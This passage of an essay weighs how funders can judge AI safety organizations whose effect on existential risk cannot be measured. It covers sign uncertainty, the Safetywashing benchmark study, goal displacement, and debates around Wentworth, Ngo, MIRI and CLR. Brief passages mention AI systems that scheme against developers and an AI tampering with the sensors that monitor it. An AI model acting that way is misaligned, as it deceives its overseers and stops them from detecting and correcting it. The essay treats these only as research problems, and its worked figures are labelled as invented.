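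All these likelihoods are invented, and the result depends heavily on what share of the evaluators that don't lower risk could still produce a convincing story about a changed decision. A delay that follows an outside report may be a coincidence, since companies also delay models over problems their own staff find. If 10% of those evaluators could produce such a story, it would raise the funder's estimate only to 46%. Minutes and dated emails make coincidences easier to rule out.

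The conclusion also depends on the starting probability. A skeptic who starts at 5% and accepts the original likelihoods should move to about 34% after a changed release decision. Two people can therefore agree about the evidence and still disagree about the grant. They should be able to say whether they differ over the starting probability or over what the evidence means, since more evidence would help resolve only the first disagreement.

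### Could there be a GiveWell for AI safety?

GiveWell is a nonprofit that recommends charities, mostly in global health, based on how much good they do per dollar. Donors have asked for something similar in AI safety, such as an estimate that giving $10 million to a particular group would cut the risk of extinction by 2035 by 0.01% to 0.1%. Nobody publishes regular estimates of this kind.

Skeptics doubt that the numbers would mean much. An analyst would have to make up the important inputs, readers would disagree about them, and different inputs would give completely different answers. The field also changes quickly. A trial of a health program can take eight years, while an approach to AI safety may go out of fashion in two or three. An election can also ruin the prospects of a group that works mainly with one party. Donors disagree about ethics too, such as how much weight to give people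 who do not exist yet.

Others think rough numbers are better than none. Writing them down forces a grantmaker to say what it believes and lets other people find the mistakes. One analyst modeled the value of a benchmark that measures how AI models treat animals, and a person involved in the project replied that it had cost about a tenth of what the analyst had assumed. If nothing else changes, that correction makes the project about ten times as cost-effective.

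The hypothetical evaluator's cost per life saved depends on how likely the hazard was to cause extinction, which none of its tests can show the funder. The earlier invented estimate gave its work a 0.048 chance of leading to an action that lowers risk. Suppose that action removes a one in 10,000 chance of the hazard killing all eight billion people alive. The evaluator's $2 million then saves about 38,000 lives on average, at $52 each. If the chance of extinction was only one in 10 million, the same money saves about 38 lives on average, at $52,000 each. A health charity that saves a life for $5,000 would save about a hundredth as many lives per dollar as the evaluator in the first case, and about ten times as many in the second.

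A private donor's model from 2024 is similarly sensitive to its inputs. In the model, policy work was about three times as cost-effective as research on controlling AI. Somewhat more pessimistic inputs raised that advantage to more than a thousandfold. Research was more cost-effective if the world had close to an even chance of solving the technical problem without government help. The donor disclosed having decided to support policy before building the model.

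The donor's median guess was that solving the technical problem would cost $100 billion and that the world would spend $1 billion. Whether a further donation is hopeless depends on how wrong those guesses could be. If the uncertainty about the ratio of cost to spending follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a typical error of a factor of three gives about a one in 70,000 chance that spending turns out to be sufficient. A typical error of a factor of 30 raises the chance to about one in 11. The median guesses are the same in both cases, so the range of uncertainty is the most important input to the estimate.

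*'GiveWell for AI Safety'* describes an attempt in 2025 to start evaluating groups in public. Its author spent about 20 hours on it over a week and warned that 100 hours might have led to quite different conclusions. The author planned to estimate the cost-effectiveness of donations to more than 50 organizations, but soon narrowed the project by sorting them by theory of change. Some groups use evaluations, audits or advocacy to try to ensure that companies build or release AI only when it is safe. Others develop the techniques that would make AI safe enough to pass such checks. Both categories included technical and policy groups, so sorting by type of work would have hidden what the groups were trying to achieve.

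The author then found 13 nonprofits working on techniques for superintelligent systems, six of which were publicly seeking donations. The author could not rank the six. Several were very small, and often the only thing a donor could read about such a group was its own request for money.

Coefficient Giving, then still called Open Philanthropy, funded the research group Timaeus several months after Manifund, a crowdfunding platform for charitable projects, had helped it start. In those early months, the lack of a grant from the largest funder was weak evidence of the quality of Timaeus's work. A donor might still reasonably treat a missing grant as a warning, since a group that needs small donations may have been turned down by people who know more. The head of an advocacy group that Open Philanthropy had turned down claimed not to know the funder's criteria. That leader wanted large funders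 to explain more of their reasoning and suggested that experts could leave anonymous verdicts such as "Right idea, wrong team."

Some evaluators have also tried more formal methods. Nuño Sempere built several cost-effectiveness models in 2021 and published what he titled "shallow" evaluations of organizations concerned with the long-term future. Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors who want to give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety, uses cost-effectiveness estimates to compare research, training and policy groups, though its method differs from GiveWell's. It has little reason to publish the estimates, since its donors can see them privately and criticizing a group could cause trouble in a small field. Manifund later published an analysis of YouTube channels about AI safety, whose audience sizes are public.

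None of these attempts makes the effect observable. They are most useful when their assumptions are explicit, for example that companies will reach human-level AI within five years and that governments will not intervene. Donors can then use the result to compare two groups if they accept the assumptions, or ignore it if they don't.

### When the direction of the effect is uncertain

People who estimate how much good a group does usually assume that its effect is good. Doubt about that is called sign uncertainty, because the true number might be negative. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, discussed it in the 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded in July 2025. The host, Rob Wiblin, asked whether a well-defined project could be 60% likely to help, or whether the odds were closer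 to 51 to 49. Karnofsky answered, "I tend to think it's worse than 51/49," and expected the odds to get even closer to 50–50 as people thought of more considerations.

Karnofsky gave examples of how research on detecting AI systems that scheme against their developers could do harm. A promising method might draw people away from one that would have worked. It might work well enough that companies feel safe and move on too early, or it might help a malicious group keep control of a powerful system. A safety researcher could even do harm by annoying the wrong official at the wrong time.

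*Why Even Experts Don’t Know What to Do About AI Risk* paraphrases this as a 49% chance that Karnofsky's actions are making things worse, and adds that Jesse Clifton resigned in 2025 as head of the Center on Long-Term Risk for similar reasons. The paraphrase omits that Karnofsky was talking about effects on the whole future, over billions of years. For a smaller goal, he found 60 to 40 more reasonable, and Wiblin suggested those odds for how the work might look in 20 to 50 years. Wiblin also thought most of this work would probably not matter in either direction.

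Karnofsky said that even malaria nets would come out very close to 50–50 if judged over all future generations. A funder who uses the remark only against AI safety groups is therefore applying it selectively. But Karnofsky also thought AI was worse than global health in one respect, because people who care about AI risk often want opposite things, while hardly anybody opposes reducing child deaths from malaria. Concentrating AI in a few projects, for instance, makes it easier to supervise but also makes it easier for a small group to seize power.

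Near-even odds reduce the expected value of a project much more than they might seem to. If a project does either a certain amount of good or the same amount of harm, the calculation is:

| Odds of helping versus harming | Expected value, as a share of the possible benefit |
|---|---|
| 60 to 40 | 0.60 − 0.40 = 20% |
| 51 to 49 | 0.51 − 0.49 = 2% |
| 50.1 to 49.9 | 0.501 − 0.499 = 0.2% |

At 51 to 49, a donor should value the project at one-fiftieth of what it would be worth if it were certain to help. Even so, two percent of a great reduction in extinction risk could be worth more than everything a small charity could achieve with certainty. But nobody can estimate the effects of AI policy to within 5%, and an error of that size could change the answer. If the possible harm is just 5% larger than the possible benefit, the expected value is 0.51 − 0.49 × 1.05 = −0.0045, and the project does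 more harm than good on average.

Wiblin objected that doubling all the work on AI safety would surely be more than 51% likely to help. Karnofsky agreed, because errors tend to cancel when there are many projects. If 101 independent projects each have a 51% chance of helping and a 49% chance of doing an equal amount of harm, the chance that they help on balance is about 58%. For 1,001 projects it is 74%, and for 10,001 it is 98%.

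The result depends on whether the projects are independent. AI safety groups share funders, read the same forums and hire one another's staff. If they all wrongly believe that frightening demonstrations make governments careful, when the demonstrations actually start an arms race, adding more groups does more harm. In the extreme case where every project is right or wrong for the same reason, the chance stays at 51% however many there are. A funder worried about whether its effect is good or bad therefore has a reason to support groups that disagree, although two groups that push policy in opposite directions may together achieve nothing.

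Sign uncertainty also makes a changed release decision weaker evidence that an evaluator lowers risk. Of the 1,000 evaluators in the earlier example, 300 might lower the risk, 200 raise it and 500 make no difference. Evaluators that raise risk can influence decisions as much as those that lower it. If 20% of both kinds change a decision in a given year, along with 2% of those that make no difference, the evaluators that change a decision include 60 that lower risk, 40 that raise it and 10 that make no difference. An evaluator that changed a decision then has a 55% chance of lowering risk, instead of 81%, and a 36% chance of raising it.

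Learning that the group changed a company's decision makes it much less likely that the group has no effect, but the odds that it helps rather than harms remain three to two. To learn the direction of the group's influence, the funder has to look at what the company did, because a changed decision could mean that the company added a safeguard, dropped an internal test after a clean report, or lost a month to a more reckless competitor.

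### Safety scores as a substitute for risk

Since nobody can measure existential risk directly, a funder may judge technical work by a measurable outcome that seems closely related, such as how well AI models score on safety benchmarks. But scores can improve because models become more capable in general, and a safety group may have contributed nothing to the improvement.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) investigated how often this happens. They combined each of 26 chat models' scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score, then checked whether safety benchmarks ranked the models in the same order. A correlation of 100% would mean an identical order, and 0% would mean no relation. For comparison, ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

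| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions about people | 33% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to get around safeguards | −31% |
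| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −67% |

*Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure AI Safety Progress?* concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks it examined closely tracked general capability or the computing power used in training. It defines "safetywashing" as presenting progress in capability as progress in safety. It blames this partly on company publicity and partly on researchers who describe ordinary work as safety research to appeal to grantmakers.

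A high correlation with capability means that the next, larger model will probably score higher anyway, so a nonprofit that works on the problem may have little counterfactual effect. The property can still be important, since truthful models are better than untruthful ones. The negative correlation for sycophancy suggests that working on it would be a better use of a nonprofit's time, since the more capable models in the study did worse. But a low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, as Ren and colleagues pointed out. A test that measures nothing would also have a low correlation.

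The study also points to a partial remedy, which is to apply a safety technique to a copy of a model and compare the copy with the original. This supplies a comparison group, which existential risk otherwise lacks, and removes differences in size and training between models. Ren and colleagues doubted that a norm of making such comparisons would last, because researchers had abandoned similar norms before, and they preferred benchmarks designed to separate safety from capability. A funder can still require the comparison in its own grants.

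These figures describe models that are more than two years old, and later studies have found further problems. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. Two benchmarks meant to measure the same safety concept should rank models in a similar order, but the correlations were often weak. This may be because at least one of the tests is bad, or because a word such as "bias" covers several different properties. Accuracy scores on BBQ, a popular bias test, correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. Desai and colleagues note that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias score that companies report for new models. Ren and colleagues had warned about one part of BBQ in 2024.

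Tests of AI agents have similar problems. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran up to 22 models on four benchmarks of agent safety. In one, R-Judge, the model reads records of an agent's behavior and decides whether each is safe. The main score gives no direct credit for recognizing safe records, and 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" gets 0.69. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower than that, although all five had some ability to tell safe records from unsafe ones.

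The small model Llama 3.1 8B had the best score of 18 models on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks. On R-Judge, it labeled only 4% of the safe records as safe, the worst result of the 18. Wang and colleagues stress that the benchmarks test different behavior, so disagreement between them does not make any of them invalid. But a developer who chose the safest model by one score could have the wrong model for another purpose. The AgentHarm score also depends on how much of a harmful task the agent completes, so an agent that tries to do harm and fails can score as well as one that refuses.

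Safety scores in general have this difficulty. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) observes that GPT-5 could count as less safe than the much older GPT-2, only because GPT-2 cannot produce a useful weapon design. It adds that safety depends on how systems, users and circumstances interact, which a fixed set of questions does not capture.

A benchmark score gives a funder a measurable step in the theory of change. If a technique raises the score only when the model also becomes more capable, the funder has evidence of a means-ends gap at that step. If the score rises with the model held constant, the technique has passed a real test, but its effect on existential risk is still unverified.

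### Does "unverifiable" mean "decoupled"?

Some people would say that a group whose effect nobody can verify already has a means-ends gap, because it takes money for a goal and cannot show progress toward it. Calling the link between its work and that goal "unverified" may sound like an excuse that every failing organization in the field could use forever.

The argument is stronger if it rests on programs that researchers could test. Microcredit and prison visits both had sensible explanations, committed staff and encouraging anecdotes. Without randomized trials, supporters of the visits could still be citing 16 teenagers out of 17 as evidence that they worked. AI safety groups also have sensible explanations and encouraging anecdotes, but no trial will ever reveal their mistakes. It would be surprising if they had avoided mistakes that people made for years in fields where results are easier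 to test.

This is a good reason to start with a low estimate. If the funder thinks only 20% of plausible programs work, it should start there instead of at 30%, and a changed release decision would then raise its estimate to 71% instead of 81%. But a low estimate does not show that a particular group has failed. To establish a gap, a critic has to show that some step in the group's theory of change does not hold, whether because the tests miss the hazards, companies ignore the findings or the safeguards don't work. A group's refusal to make an easy check would not prove a gap, but it would justify withholding money.

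The opposite view is that paying for an unverifiable effect can be a reasonable bet. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct communications link to reduce the danger of accidental nuclear war. Nobody can measure how much it reduced that danger, but few people would call it decoupled from its purpose. Imperfect predictions can also be useful. Brinkman and colleagues argue in *Why Even Experts Don’t Know What to Do About AI Risk* that specialists can often name particular reasons why a project is unlikely to work. If so, choosing carefully among projects is better than choosing at random, even when nobody can confirm the results.

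The stakes are large enough to make the bet look easy to justify. A health charity that saves a life for $5,000 would save 400 people with the evaluator's $2 million. For a funder who counts only the eight billion people now alive, the evaluator would match that by lowering the chance of extinction by one in 20 million. If its work is 51% likely to lower the risk and 49% likely to raise it by the same amount, the effect has to be 50 times as large, or one in 400,000. Counting future generations would make both thresholds far lower, but on Karnofsky's account it would also push the odds closer to 50–50.

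Nobody can distinguish a one-in-20-million reduction in existential risk from a one-in-two-billion reduction, or from none. If supporters only had to say that such a small effect was possible, they could justify almost any activity. For example, a yoga class for AI engineers might make one of them calmer on the day of a crucial decision. Large stakes are a reason to look for ways to reduce the risk, but they are not evidence that a particular group has found one.

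Those who defend the bet therefore have to show more than a possible benefit. They should have evidence for the steps that anyone can check, such as whether the tests find hazards and whether somebody acts on them. For the last step, they need an argument specific enough to be wrong, including how the work could do harm and why the benefit is likely to be greater. They should also say why this is a better use of the money than the next proposal, and which result would lead them to stop. An evaluator that has detected most planted hazards, changed a decision and kept the company from dropping other precautions has a reasonable claim to be a good bet. One that has only published six reports and points to the importance of preventing extinction has given its funder no new reason to expect a benefit.

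## Look for signs that the goal has been replaced

An evaluator's staff can't observe existential risk any better than its funder can, so they tend to decide what to do each week by what they can see, such as how close the sixth report is to completion or how the last call with the grantmaker went. After a few years, completing reports and keeping the grantmaker happy may have become their actual goals. A funder who suspects this can't check by measuring the group's effect on the risk, so it has to judge by how the group behaves.

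### How a means becomes the goal

Sociologists call it goal displacement when people come to pursue a means, a rule or a measure in place of the goal. Robert Merton's *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940) describes how this happens. A large office needs officials who apply its rules reliably, so it trains them to do so and promotes the ones who do. The officials grow attached to the rules, and in Merton's phrase "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value." This causes trouble in cases the rules weren't written for. Merton's example was Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian who flew the American explorer Richard Byrd over the South Pole in 1929. American officials decided that Balchen did not qualify for citizenship because the expedition had interrupted the five years of continuous residence that applicants needed. The officials didn't have to be lazy or dishonest to reach that decision,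 since they were applying the rules as they had been trained to do.

Warner and Havens (1968), in *Goal Displacement and the Intangibility of Organizational Goals*, connected displacement to goals that are hard to pin down. Anyone can see whether an agency set up to build a bridge has built it. An organization meant to strengthen faith or improve community life has no such check, and its staff can drift toward things they can count, such as meetings and members, or toward keeping the organization going. Preventing an AI catastrophe is also a highly intangible goal, since success would leave no event to observe.

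Accounting researchers have studied a related mistake in the laboratory called surrogation, which means treating a measure as if it were the thing it measures. A manager who games a customer survey knows that a higher score doesn't mean happier customers, but one who surrogates has stopped noticing the difference.

In *Lost in Translation* (2012), Choi, Hecht and Tayler asked participants to act as managers of a company that tracked its strategy with performance measures. The researchers paid some participants according to a single measure of a strategic aim, and others according to several measures of the same aim. When making decisions, participants paid on one measure were more prone to treat a measure as though it were the strategy than those paid on several. This is likely because people who work with several imperfect measures find it easier to remember that none of them is the real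 aim.

*Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013), by the same researchers, found that participants surrogated less when they had a say in choosing the strategy. Discussing the strategy without a say in the choice did not reduce surrogation. This fits the interviews with Bay Area charities, where plans were more likely to become routine if people beyond the director and the board had helped write them.

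These were short role-playing exercises, so they show that tying pay to one number can cause surrogation, but not how often it happens in a nonprofit. Still, ten salaries at the hypothetical evaluator depend on one number, "six evaluations a year."

Financial records can have a similar influence. At a development charity in Sri Lanka, an accounting ritual came to shape the work. Something similar could happen gradually at the evaluator. Suppose its funder asks for the cost of each completed test, and the director starts checking the figures every month. Open-ended searches for unfamiliar hazards look expensive because they take weeks and often find nothing. The next year's plan includes fewer of them, and the following year's includes none. The evaluator has then stopped looking for the most dangerous capabilities without anyone deciding that it should, while its reports still arrive on time.

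### A policy that survives for other reasons

People can keep believing in a practice, and keep using it, even when it doesn't serve its purpose. Dick (2015) studied such a case in *From Rational Myth to Self-Fulfilling Prophecy?*. British police forces let officers work part-time, officially to keep the skills and experience of people, mainly women, who might otherwise leave. The units that employed part-time officers seemed to gain little from the policy, and people there thought it got in the way of police work. Dick's earlier case study of one force, *Between a rock and a hard place* (2004), found that managers and part-time officers understood part-time work differently and that their needs were hard to reconcile.

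Confidence in the policy survived anyway. Dick explained this with another of Merton's distinctions, between a policy's manifest function (its official purpose) and its latent functions (effects that nobody announces). The latent function here was to make managers answerable for accommodating part-time officers. Because managers might have to justify a refusal, they were unwilling to refuse.

The official purpose still mattered because it helped managers tolerate the inefficiency. Dick called this "institutional satisficing," where satisficing means settling for something good enough. Managers could also cite the need to retain skills when they defended controversial ways of fitting part-time officers into frontline jobs. As a result, the policy sometimes achieved its purpose, more or less by luck.

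The case is an ambiguous example of failure, because Dick's judgment concerns the benefits to individual units. A force as a whole might gain from keeping an experienced officer even if the officer's own unit is worse off. But the case shows that a policy's survival is poor evidence that it works, since a practice can last because dropping it would be awkward for somebody.

Safety evaluations could also have latent functions. They let a company show that outsiders have examined its model, give funders something definite to pay for, and provide careers for people who want to work on AI risk. Evaluations can have these functions and still be useful, and whether they reduce risk depends on other evidence. But a funder can ask who would object if the hypothetical evaluator stopped work tomorrow. It is a good sign if the engineers who build the company's safeguards would miss the reports. If only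 its public relations staff would miss them, the reports probably serve a purpose that the grant proposal does not mention.

### Three signs inside an organization

A board member can look for the three consequences that Bromley and Powell expected from means-ends decoupling. Organizations become more complex internally, because they add a procedure or position for each outside demand and then have to coordinate them. They also keep reforming themselves, because nobody can show that the current approach works, so there is always a case for a new one. Finally, the added complexity and repeated reforms take time and money away from the core work.

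| Sign | How it might look at the hypothetical evaluator | A harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Growing complexity | Three of the ten staff now handle reporting, compliance and relations with funders, up from one two years ago | Companies demand stricter security before they give access to unreleased models |
| Perpetual reform | The evaluator has its third theory of change in three years, and the six reports look the same as before | AI models changed so much that the old theories no longer applied |
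| Diverted resources | Hands-on testing has fallen from 300 hours per report to 180 | Better software runs the same tests faster |

At $200,000 per person, the two extra people in the first row cost $400,000 a year, a fifth of the $2 million grant. A funder can't tell from this figure alone whether the harmless explanation is true, so it should ask what the extra staff make possible. If a company gave the evaluator four more weeks with its model because of the new security procedures, the $400,000 may have been well spent.

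The second row is the most useful because the theory of change and the work should change together. If the evaluator decides to work for regulators instead of companies but keeps producing the same six reports, that suggests it found the new explanation after choosing the reports. This can happen without dishonesty, since people who believe in their work can usually think of a reason why it matters.

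All three signs are easier to see over several years than in one. Ordinary growth, bad management or a demanding funder can also produce them, so they give a board member reason to ask whether the goal has been replaced, but not enough evidence to conclude that it has.

### Does AI safety work where progress is easy?

Some of the harshest claims that AI safety has replaced its goal come from people in the field. In December 2024 the researcher John Wentworth published *The Field of AI Alignment*, an essay about alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He compared most AI safety researchers to the drunk in an old joke who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. According to Wentworth, they choose easy problems instead of ones that humanity's survival might depend on, which he calls "streetlighting."

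The essay mostly takes this claim as given, refers doubters to other writing, and focuses on how such a pattern could arise. Its main explanation is selection, which Wentworth illustrates with two imaginary newcomers. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows even when its reports could be misleading. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, realizes she has no way to approach it, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a human judge find the truth. He produces small but tangible results, feels he is making progress, and gets another grant. A funder can easily see that Bob has made progress on something but can hardly measure whether it helps humanity survive.

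Selection can change what a field works on without changing anyone's mind. Suppose 50 researchers start on a hard problem and 50 on an easier one. Each year, 60% of those on the hard problem give up or lose their funding, compared with 10% of those on the easier one. After three years, about three people are left on the hard problem and 36 on the easier one, or 92% of those who remain. All 39 may still care about the original goal and work on the problem they chose at the start.

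Wentworth also describes how companies select which views on safety to adopt. A chief executive who wants to build powerful AI first, and needs a safety strategy, consults two thinkers. One believes safety is incompatible with racing, while the other's views, read generously, might allow racing. The executive adopts the second thinker's views, and the version that spreads through the company is friendlier to racing than the original. The executive may be cynical or sincerely find the convenient view more convincing.

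Wentworth thinks selection is only part of the explanation, because newcomers drift toward easy problems even before a funder has judged them. He calls the other cause "flinching away." In his example, Carol studies the same problem as Alice and notices that an AI system could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. If it did, people might never learn that something had gone wrong, and the usual method of finding and fixing mistakes would fail. Carol wonders for a few seconds how to manage without reliable sensors, sees nowhere to start, and goes back to something easier.

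Carol finds her reasons afterward. She may add an assumption that makes the problem easier and say the problem is impossible without it. She may call her work a useful step, or say that it will help with near-term AI systems, which can then solve the harder problem. Wentworth thinks that most often she doesn't ask whether the work is useful, because the people around her treat it as if it is.

His remedy is to recruit people with roughly the technical ability of someone with a physics PhD, and to let them form a community mostly separate from the existing field. He blames the shortage of such people on student effective altruism clubs, which had been the main source of recruits. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources.

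### The replies

One researcher doubted that flinching happens in the way Wentworth describes, because people in the field gain respect by pointing out new difficulties. Someone else replied that it certainly does, and recalled people saying openly some years earlier that the real problems were too hard, they had to eat, and they would look for funding for something vaguely related. A third commenter, who had met 100 to 200 people working mainly on AI safety, thought most of them chose comfortable, tractable work. These anecdotes are much better evidence that people choose tractable work on purpose than that they recoil from a hard question and invent a reason.

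The researcher who doubted the flinching also said that nearly all the alignment researchers they knew described themselves as working on the main problem, and that about 90% seemed to be doing work that would help, with Redwood Research and METR among the examples. The researcher argued that if these people were deceiving themselves, Wentworth should be able to convince them that their projects were doomed, and that he could not.

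Wentworth answered this by saying that someone who flinches will replace each defeated reason with another. In conversation, he said, people often concede that their project falls short of what is needed and then say it is valuable anyway, perhaps as part of a larger solution. This may accurately describe many conversations, but it has a weakness as evidence. The theory predicts the same behavior whether a researcher's reason is good or bad, so someone who defends a project well looks like someone who is good at rationalizing. To learn more, a funder would have to ask the researcher in advance which result would persuade them to stop, and then see whether they do stop if it arrives.

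Others defended the research itself. An organizer of ILIAD, a theory conference that Wentworth praised, objected to his dismissal of other approaches. The organizer thought debate and similar ways of supervising AI systems were vital, and that frightening demonstrations had probably influenced policy far more than long theoretical essays. There may also be too little time for theory to produce useful results. Another theorist agreed that practical work was valuable but thought an additional researcher would now contribute more in theory, where fewer people work.

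Two reviewers later posted opposite verdicts under Wentworth's essay. One found many parts insightful, including the account of flinching, but added that researchers can do great work by following their curiosity without aiming at the big problem. The other said that Wentworth was wrong about checkable facts, such as the technical background of MATS participants, and that much of what he called streetlighting was a sensible choice to prioritize tractable problems. The second reviewer also relayed the observation that most work in many fields is poor while a few people do good work anyway, so AI safety may be no worse than the rest of science.

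Another set of invented numbers illustrates the point about tractability. Suppose a team has a 1% chance of solving a hard problem, and solving it would remove half the risk from AI. The expected reduction is 0.5% of the risk. If the team has a 50% chance of solving an easier problem, and solving that would remove 2% of the risk, the expected reduction is 1%, and the team should choose the easier problem. But if solving the easier problem would remove only 0.2% of the risk, the expected reduction is 0.1%, and the hard problem is five times as good a use of the team's time.

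So working on problems where progress is easy is a sign of displacement only if the researchers have stopped asking how much those problems matter. Wentworth concedes that, on the selection model, the easy problems might be the right ones. His essay explains how a field could end up working on the wrong problems without anyone noticing, which is plausible because funders do reward visible results. But it doesn't show that this has happened, and he didn't intend it to.

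People can also be drawn to hard problems because they enjoy them. In a comment on the first of Richard Ngo's *What just happened?* retrospectives, an early contributor to agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal agent would reason and choose, wrote that the field has little connection to the AI systems now under development. The contributor called it "an extremely fun field of math/philosophy" and preferred not to oversell it. A funder who supports such work because it is difficult may be paying for the researchers' enjoyment.

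### When safety work advances the technology

The second retrospective, *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization*, is by Richard Ngo, who worked on safety at Google DeepMind and later joined OpenAI. Its accusation is more serious than Wentworth's. Ngo argues that people who set out to make AI safer played a major part in making it more powerful, and that the line between the two kinds of research has nearly disappeared. He calls the tendency to produce the opposite of one's stated goal "pessimization."

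Ngo traces the problem to how researchers justified their projects. The community planned to advance safety faster than capabilities, but almost any project helps a little in some possible futures. A researcher with a strong reason to want a project, such as a job at a leading company, can focus on those futures.

Ngo gives the example of WebGPT, an OpenAI system that let a language model browse the internet. He remembers a colleague presenting it as safety work, roughly because models that can look things up would be more honest, and several researchers who cared about safety joined the project. WebGPT became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, which a researcher on the team around that time described to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web." ChatGPT's release in 2022 drew many billions of dollars into AI.

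Another example is the overhang argument, which holds that making progress today is safer because easy progress put off now will arrive later in a dangerous rush. Ngo doesn't deny that this could be true of a particular bottleneck, but objects that different people used it to defend speeding up algorithms, investment and public awareness, each assuming that something else would hold AI back. If people find a reason to speed up every input, nothing is left to slow progress later.

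The essay is more persuasive because Ngo includes himself. He recalls Sam Altman arguing that faster progress in algorithms would reduce a dangerous surplus of computing power. Ngo took the argument at face value until he heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would add to the surplus. He describes his earlier reaction as flinching from the thought that Altman might not mean what he said. He also found that he had once voted down a post critical of AI companies, he thinks because he feared alienating OpenAI. Others had questioned whether this kind of flinch exists, and Ngo gives a firsthand report of it, though it is only one person's memory.

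Some of this history is disputed. Paul Christiano, whose ideas about safety influenced OpenAI's early work, helped develop a training method that rewards a model for answers people prefer. He has since argued that the method mattered little to ChatGPT's success and that training on examples of good conversations would have had a similar effect. Ngo finds this hard to believe. But he doesn't claim that faster progress has been bad for the world, which would require the kind of large-scale prediction he distrusts. He argues that people who regularly achieve the opposite of what they intend should not have great power.

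A reader of the first retrospective offered the simpler explanation that capabilities were easier to advance than safety, especially when AI systems were weak. Drawing attention to the dangers of powerful AI was also bound to inspire some people to build it. If so, the community might have achieved the same poor ratio of safety to capability whatever it did, and it is not clear that anyone made a mistake. Another reader expected many people to think the world is better off with Anthropic, because it has done good safety research that a different leading developer might not have done.

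These replies show how hard it is to infer a displaced goal from a bad outcome. A researcher can sincerely aim at safety, reason carefully and still speed up the technology. Displacement is more likely if a group's arguments change from year to year but always favor the project that brings money, prestige or access to powerful people, because the group probably isn't choosing projects based on those arguments. The *Safetywashing* study found a milder form of the same confusion, in which safety scores rose along with general capability. A funder can check for displacement by comparing a group's past proposals and asking whether its reasoning has ever led it to turn down a project it wanted to do.

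### Two changes of course

If a group gives up its own work because it has come to doubt it, that seems to be evidence that its goal has not been replaced. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has done this twice. In 2005 it turned from speeding up AI to making it safe, and it then spent much of the next two decades on technical alignment research. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), MIRI began to shift toward policy and communications in mid-2023 and announced the change in early 2024.

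MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* attributed the institute's change in priorities to increasing pessimism that anyone would solve the alignment problem in time, and to somewhat greater hope that governments could agree to stop development of the most advanced AI for a very long time. MIRI's communications strategy, published that May, put policy, communications and technical governance research ahead of technical alignment research. A member of its communications team later wrote that the institute still did some alignment research, though much less than before. MIRI's new governance researchers, including Barnett and Scher, have since listed about 400 questions about how the world might halt dangerous AI development and what could happen if it does not.

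The change almost exactly matches Wentworth's story of Alice, who also realized that she had no way to make progress on a hard problem and moved to technical governance. He presents her as the honest one, but her move still leaves one fewer person working on the hard problem. A group can therefore act with complete integrity and still add to the pattern he complains about.

The change is decent evidence that MIRI's staff were still asking whether their work served the goal. An institute that cared only about continuing its research would have had little reason to announce that the research would probably not succeed in time. The change also had drawbacks for MIRI. A reader who welcomed its strategy update wondered whether staff hired for their technical knowledge and their optimism about alignment could do work that required such different skills.

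MIRI does not seem to have changed because it needed money, though the evidence is thin. A summary of its end-of-year update for 2024 put its reserves at two years of spending, with future funding uncertain, so it was probably not desperate for a new donor. It is harder to rule out that MIRI was following fashion. In 2023 ChatGPT had just made AI a subject of ordinary conversation, and politicians were listening to warnings they had ignored a year earlier. That gave a group with a warning good reason to speak up, but it would also have tempted one that merely wanted attention, so the timing alone does not show which motive MIRI had.

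The change also doesn't show whether the new work is effective. A campaign's readers, interviews and meetings with officials are easy to count, and MIRI could start treating those counts as the goal as easily as an evaluator could with its reports. MIRI's pessimism doesn't show that alignment research is hopeless, either. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit an AI safety job because he thought current methods would be enough and saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He and MIRI turned away from similar work for opposite reasons, which can't both be right.

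Jesse Clifton's doubts went further than MIRI's. In January 2025, Clifton stepped down as executive director of the Center on Long-Term Risk, which tries to reduce s-risks (risks of suffering on an enormous scale), mainly by studying how to prevent conflict between powerful AI systems. *Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk* attributes this to Clifton's growing conviction that "we are clueless about the sign" of efforts to reduce these risks. This is sign uncertainty about whether the efforts reduce or increase total suffering. MIRI had concluded that one approach would probably fail and picked another. Clifton's argument applied to every approach to the center's goal, so changing the program would not have answered it.

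One commenter replied that we can judge an action's effects well enough by looking at about the first hundred years. If so, the doubt about the very distant future matters far less.

The Center on Long-Term Risk carried on under new leaders and, according to its 2025 review, sought $400,000 to meet its 2026 budget. Its interim research director, Mia Taylor, also left in August 2025. The center's *Summer Update 2025* explains that Taylor expected to do more good by working on other priorities for the long-term future. The remaining staff may have considered the same arguments and found them unconvincing. That would be a normal disagreement among people with the same goal, so the center's decision to continue after Taylor left doesn't prove that it is serving itself.

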